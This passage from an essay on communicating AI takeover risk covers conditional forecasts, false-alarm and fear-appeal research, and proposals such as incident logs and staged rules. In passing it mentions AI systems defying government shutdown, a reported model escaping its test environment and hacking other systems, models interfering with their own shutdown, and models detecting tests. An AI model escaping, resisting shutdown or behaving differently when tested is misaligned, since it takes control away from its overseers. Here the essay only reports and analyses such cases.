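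| Remedy | Slow down, and stop improving training algorithms until security is better | How much this would lower the risk |

Most of these details came after the first sentence, where a headline writer could easily drop them. The line under Wells's own headline is "AI will probably kill most of us", although the passages he quotes give even odds of a takeover, on a condition, followed by a reasonable likelihood of many deaths. The safest place for a condition is inside the sentence that people will quote. Christiano's sentence could become:

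> If the leading AI companies keep improving their models as fast as they can, there is a 50 per cent chance that by 9 November 2029 the US government will have spent 30 days trying and failing to shut down AI systems that are defying its orders. If that happens, there is a __ per cent chance that more than a million people will die as a result within a year.

Christiano gave the 50 per cent and the date. The 30 days and the million deaths are examples of tests that a neutral judge could apply, and only Christiano can fill in the blank.

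Even this version would be only a weak test of his view. If the companies race ahead and no takeover happens, that outcome would be only twice as likely if there had been no danger as it would be if his figure were right. If a takeover does happen, there may be nobody left to check the forecast. Forecasts of events that would come before a takeover would help. Christiano gave one when he told Patel that, unless development slows, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year. He could add the chance that an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and run there for a month before anyone stops it.

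### Forecasts in pairs

The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making two forecasts, one assuming nobody responds to the danger and one assuming people do. Christiano gave a number only for the forecast in which nobody responds. He said that if governments slowed AI down, the risk would be lower but still "exceptionally high".

If he put that second risk at 20 per cent, slowing down would cut the risk by 30 percentage points. If he also thought there was a 40 per cent chance of a slowdown, his overall estimate would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 per cent. Someone who heard only the 38 per cent could not tell whether he thought a slowdown would be useless or just unlikely to happen.

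To measure how much a slowdown would reduce the risk, the forecaster should say in the second forecast what would happen if governments slowed AI down now, with everything else the same. Governments might slow AI down only after a frightening accident, so the risk could be higher in a world where they do so than in one where they never see a reason to. Only one forecast in each pair will be scored, because only one of the conditions can come about.

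Many forecasters work out only what would happen if nobody reacted, then present it as a prediction of what will happen. The researcher Stefan Schubert calls this "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to assume that people will walk into a disaster without reacting. He suggests that it occurs because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because people often blur predictions with warnings. He adds that someone might also do it on purpose, since everybody expects some action to be taken and "disaster will come unless we act" therefore frightens people less than "disaster will probably come".

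The record partly supports Schubert. Only 10 of the 34 tested claims came true. People averted the harm in four others because of the warning, and prevented it in three more for other reasons. But the remaining 17 claims failed, so exaggeration was the more common fault. People also failed for decades to prevent the harm from leaded petrol and asbestos. Christiano, at least, allowed for a response, saying he hoped the risk was below 50% because governments might slow AI development.

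### Do false alarms cost trust?

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In a 2009 study of tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that, other things being equal, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, who had "no doubt" that false alarms killed people there in 2011, when almost 80 per cent of warnings had been false.

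Surveys are less clear about whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. Residents had little idea what the rate was, and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely also notice the mistakes. An earlier survey by Trainor and others (2015) also found that people misjudged the rate, but in that survey people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act.

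Death counts are better evidence of how people behave than survey answers are. But storms may also be harder to forecast in areas with many false alarms, and statistics can only partly correct for this. False alarms probably do some damage, though less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Forecasters who issue fewer warnings to avoid false alarms also miss more storms.

Tornado research is only a rough guide to AI, because one weather service issues many similar warnings, while AI warnings come from many people, concern different dangers and may take years to prove right or wrong. But someone who warns of a 10 per cent risk should say at the start that nothing will happen nine times out of ten. An explanation afterwards may also help. In 1996 Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both threatened South Carolina before striking North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the false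 alarm over Bertha had little influence on whether people evacuated for Fran.

### Fear needs something to do

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of frightening messages, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put a typical recipient ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired, and the messages worked better when they told people they could do something effective.

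An earlier review, by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues in 2013, found that fear changed behaviour only when people thought they had an effective way to respond. It was based on just six experiments, because it included only those that varied both the threat and the remedy and measured what people did. The two reviews disagree about whether fear works without a feasible action, but both found that it works better with one.

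An experiment at Yale in 1965 shows that a warning may need to tell people in practical detail how to act. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave students booklets about tetanus. A more frightening booklet did not get more of them vaccinated, but adding a campus map and asking them to plan when they would go raised the share vaccinated from about 3 to 28 per cent.

Most of this research is about health, where people can protect themselves. Individuals can't protect themselves from an AI takeover, so a warning has to offer something like a particular law to support, and people have to believe that the law would work. For a master's degree at Oxford, Johanna compared frightening and hopeful warnings in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* She divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, which read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixed one or nothing. The frightening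 article raised the share who called the risk of extinction "extremely high" from 2 to 9 per cent, though readers found it less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. Support was highest after the hopeful one, partly because its readers had more faith in regulation, but the differences between the articles could have been chance. The study used only one article for each emotion, and Johanna advises caution because she tested too many things at once.

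### Experiments on messages about AI

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this criticism and called such talk "fearmongering".

The best test of this complaint so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some read five headlines about AI destroying humanity, others read about present harms such as bias or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The extinction headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people considered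 more likely than a catastrophe throughout.

The one contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third experiment, which had more people, did not reproduce it. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a few headlines distract readers from present harms. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, they don't show whether talk of extinction diverts regulators' time or research money, which is part of what critics such as Gary Marcus are complaining about.

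Direct warnings can change minds quickly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", made little or no difference to readers' views. Articles about the dangers of AI, which 97 of the 815 participants read, changed views substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk to humanity from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent after a talk and discussion at Harvard. However, an audience with a starting median of 50 per cent is hardly typical of the public, and persuading it does not make the higher estimate more accurate.

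A warning can change people's beliefs without getting them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to choose the most and least compelling of 18 messages, shown four at a time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers are campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, but they measured which messages people preferred, so the study doesn't show whether those messages would lead to more letters or votes.

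Focus groups run by the consultancy Engagious suggest why extinction messages do poorly. In July 2026 the moderators cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, but conservatives did not find them convincing, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In August the moderators described a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and hacked other systems, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. The groups were small and the script had changed in other ways, but the result fits the historical record, in which warnings based on observed effects did best. An honest speaker would add that such an incident is evidence about the hazard but little evidence of how large a future disaster would be.

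### Honest or effective?

Choosing words for their effect can conflict with telling the whole truth. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem to *Discover* magazine in 1989. He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, had to include every doubt. But they also wanted to make the world better, which required media coverage, so they had to offer "scary scenarios" and make "little mention of any doubts we might have". He said each of them had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

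Critics have quoted this ever since as an admission that climate scientists exaggerate. In 1996 Julian Simon, the economist who had won the bet about metals, published a version without the last sentence. That omission was unfair, but the critics have a point even about the full quotation, because balancing honesty against something else suggests giving up some honesty.

Schneider answered that anyone who appears on television has a few seconds, and that experts who insist on every caveat leave the subject to people who are less careful. He recommended comparisons that convey both urgency and doubt, backed by articles and books with the full details. This is a good defence of leaving out detail, but it does not excuse sounding surer than the evidence allows, as David Viner did when he said that snow would be very rare in Britain within a few years.

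Admitting doubt may also do less harm than Schneider feared. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a range of numbers instead of a single figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague phrases about uncertainty reduced it more. "Between 5 and 20 per cent" is therefore probably more honest and more convincing than "we can't be sure, but the risk is serious".

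Campaigners who fear extinction face a newer form of the dilemma if they follow Trippenbach's advice and talk about jobs. Job losses are a real concern, but listeners who never hear the campaigners' main fear cannot judge it, and may support retraining schemes that do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

### Leaving evidence behind

If a warning about AI succeeded in preventing harm, it would seem unnecessary afterward, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Those who act on the warning can prepare for this by collecting evidence as they go.

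People who warn about AI can keep a public log of accidents and near misses, as American aviation has done since 1976 with confidential reports from pilots and others. The log has to include how much people use AI systems. If incidents double from 10 to 20 while use grows from one million tasks to five million, the rate has fallen from 10 to 4 per million.

Companies can also publish thresholds in advance. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that interferes with its own shutdown in more than one in 1,000 trials. Outsiders could then see whether the model exceeded the threshold and whether the company kept its promise. People who issue warnings should publish thresholds too, including the results that would make them withdraw the warning.

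The clearest evidence about the year 2000 bug came from customers who happened to skip a free upgrade. AI developers can create such a comparison on purpose by keeping a copy of a model without a safety fix and giving both versions the same tests. They should do this only where an escape is very unlikely, and the result is weaker evidence if the models can tell they are being tested. Where the possible harm is minor, a company could give a new safeguard to some customers a month before the rest.

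It also helps to write down why somebody acted, as President Kennedy's advisers did when they mentioned *Silent Spring* in their report on pesticides.

### Rules in stages

AI developers could copy the staged precautions that biologists agreed on at Asilomar, with two corrections. Rules for AI should set dates for review. They should also make it easier to get permission for safety tests than for other risky work, because the first American rules for biologists held up the experiments that measured the danger.

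Other parts of the scheme would be harder to transfer. Biologists could assign an experiment to a level before it began, because they knew which genes they would use. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they would have to test it repeatedly during training and stop if it reached a higher level. Weakened bacteria were supposed to die outside the laboratory, but a stolen model works just as well on the thief's computers. The National Institutes of Health could withhold grants from scientists who broke the rules, but AI companies raise their own money, so governments would need laws to enforce similar rules.

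Christiano's remedy resembles the pause of 1974, because it applies to one kind of work and is meant to end. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Otherwise, he argues, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary might steal its methods and race ahead. He expects better security to take months, possibly six to twelve. He admits that few people share his view, but thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. The companies would also need to agree beforehand on what would end the pause, for example a hired team of hackers trying for three months to steal the algorithms and failing.
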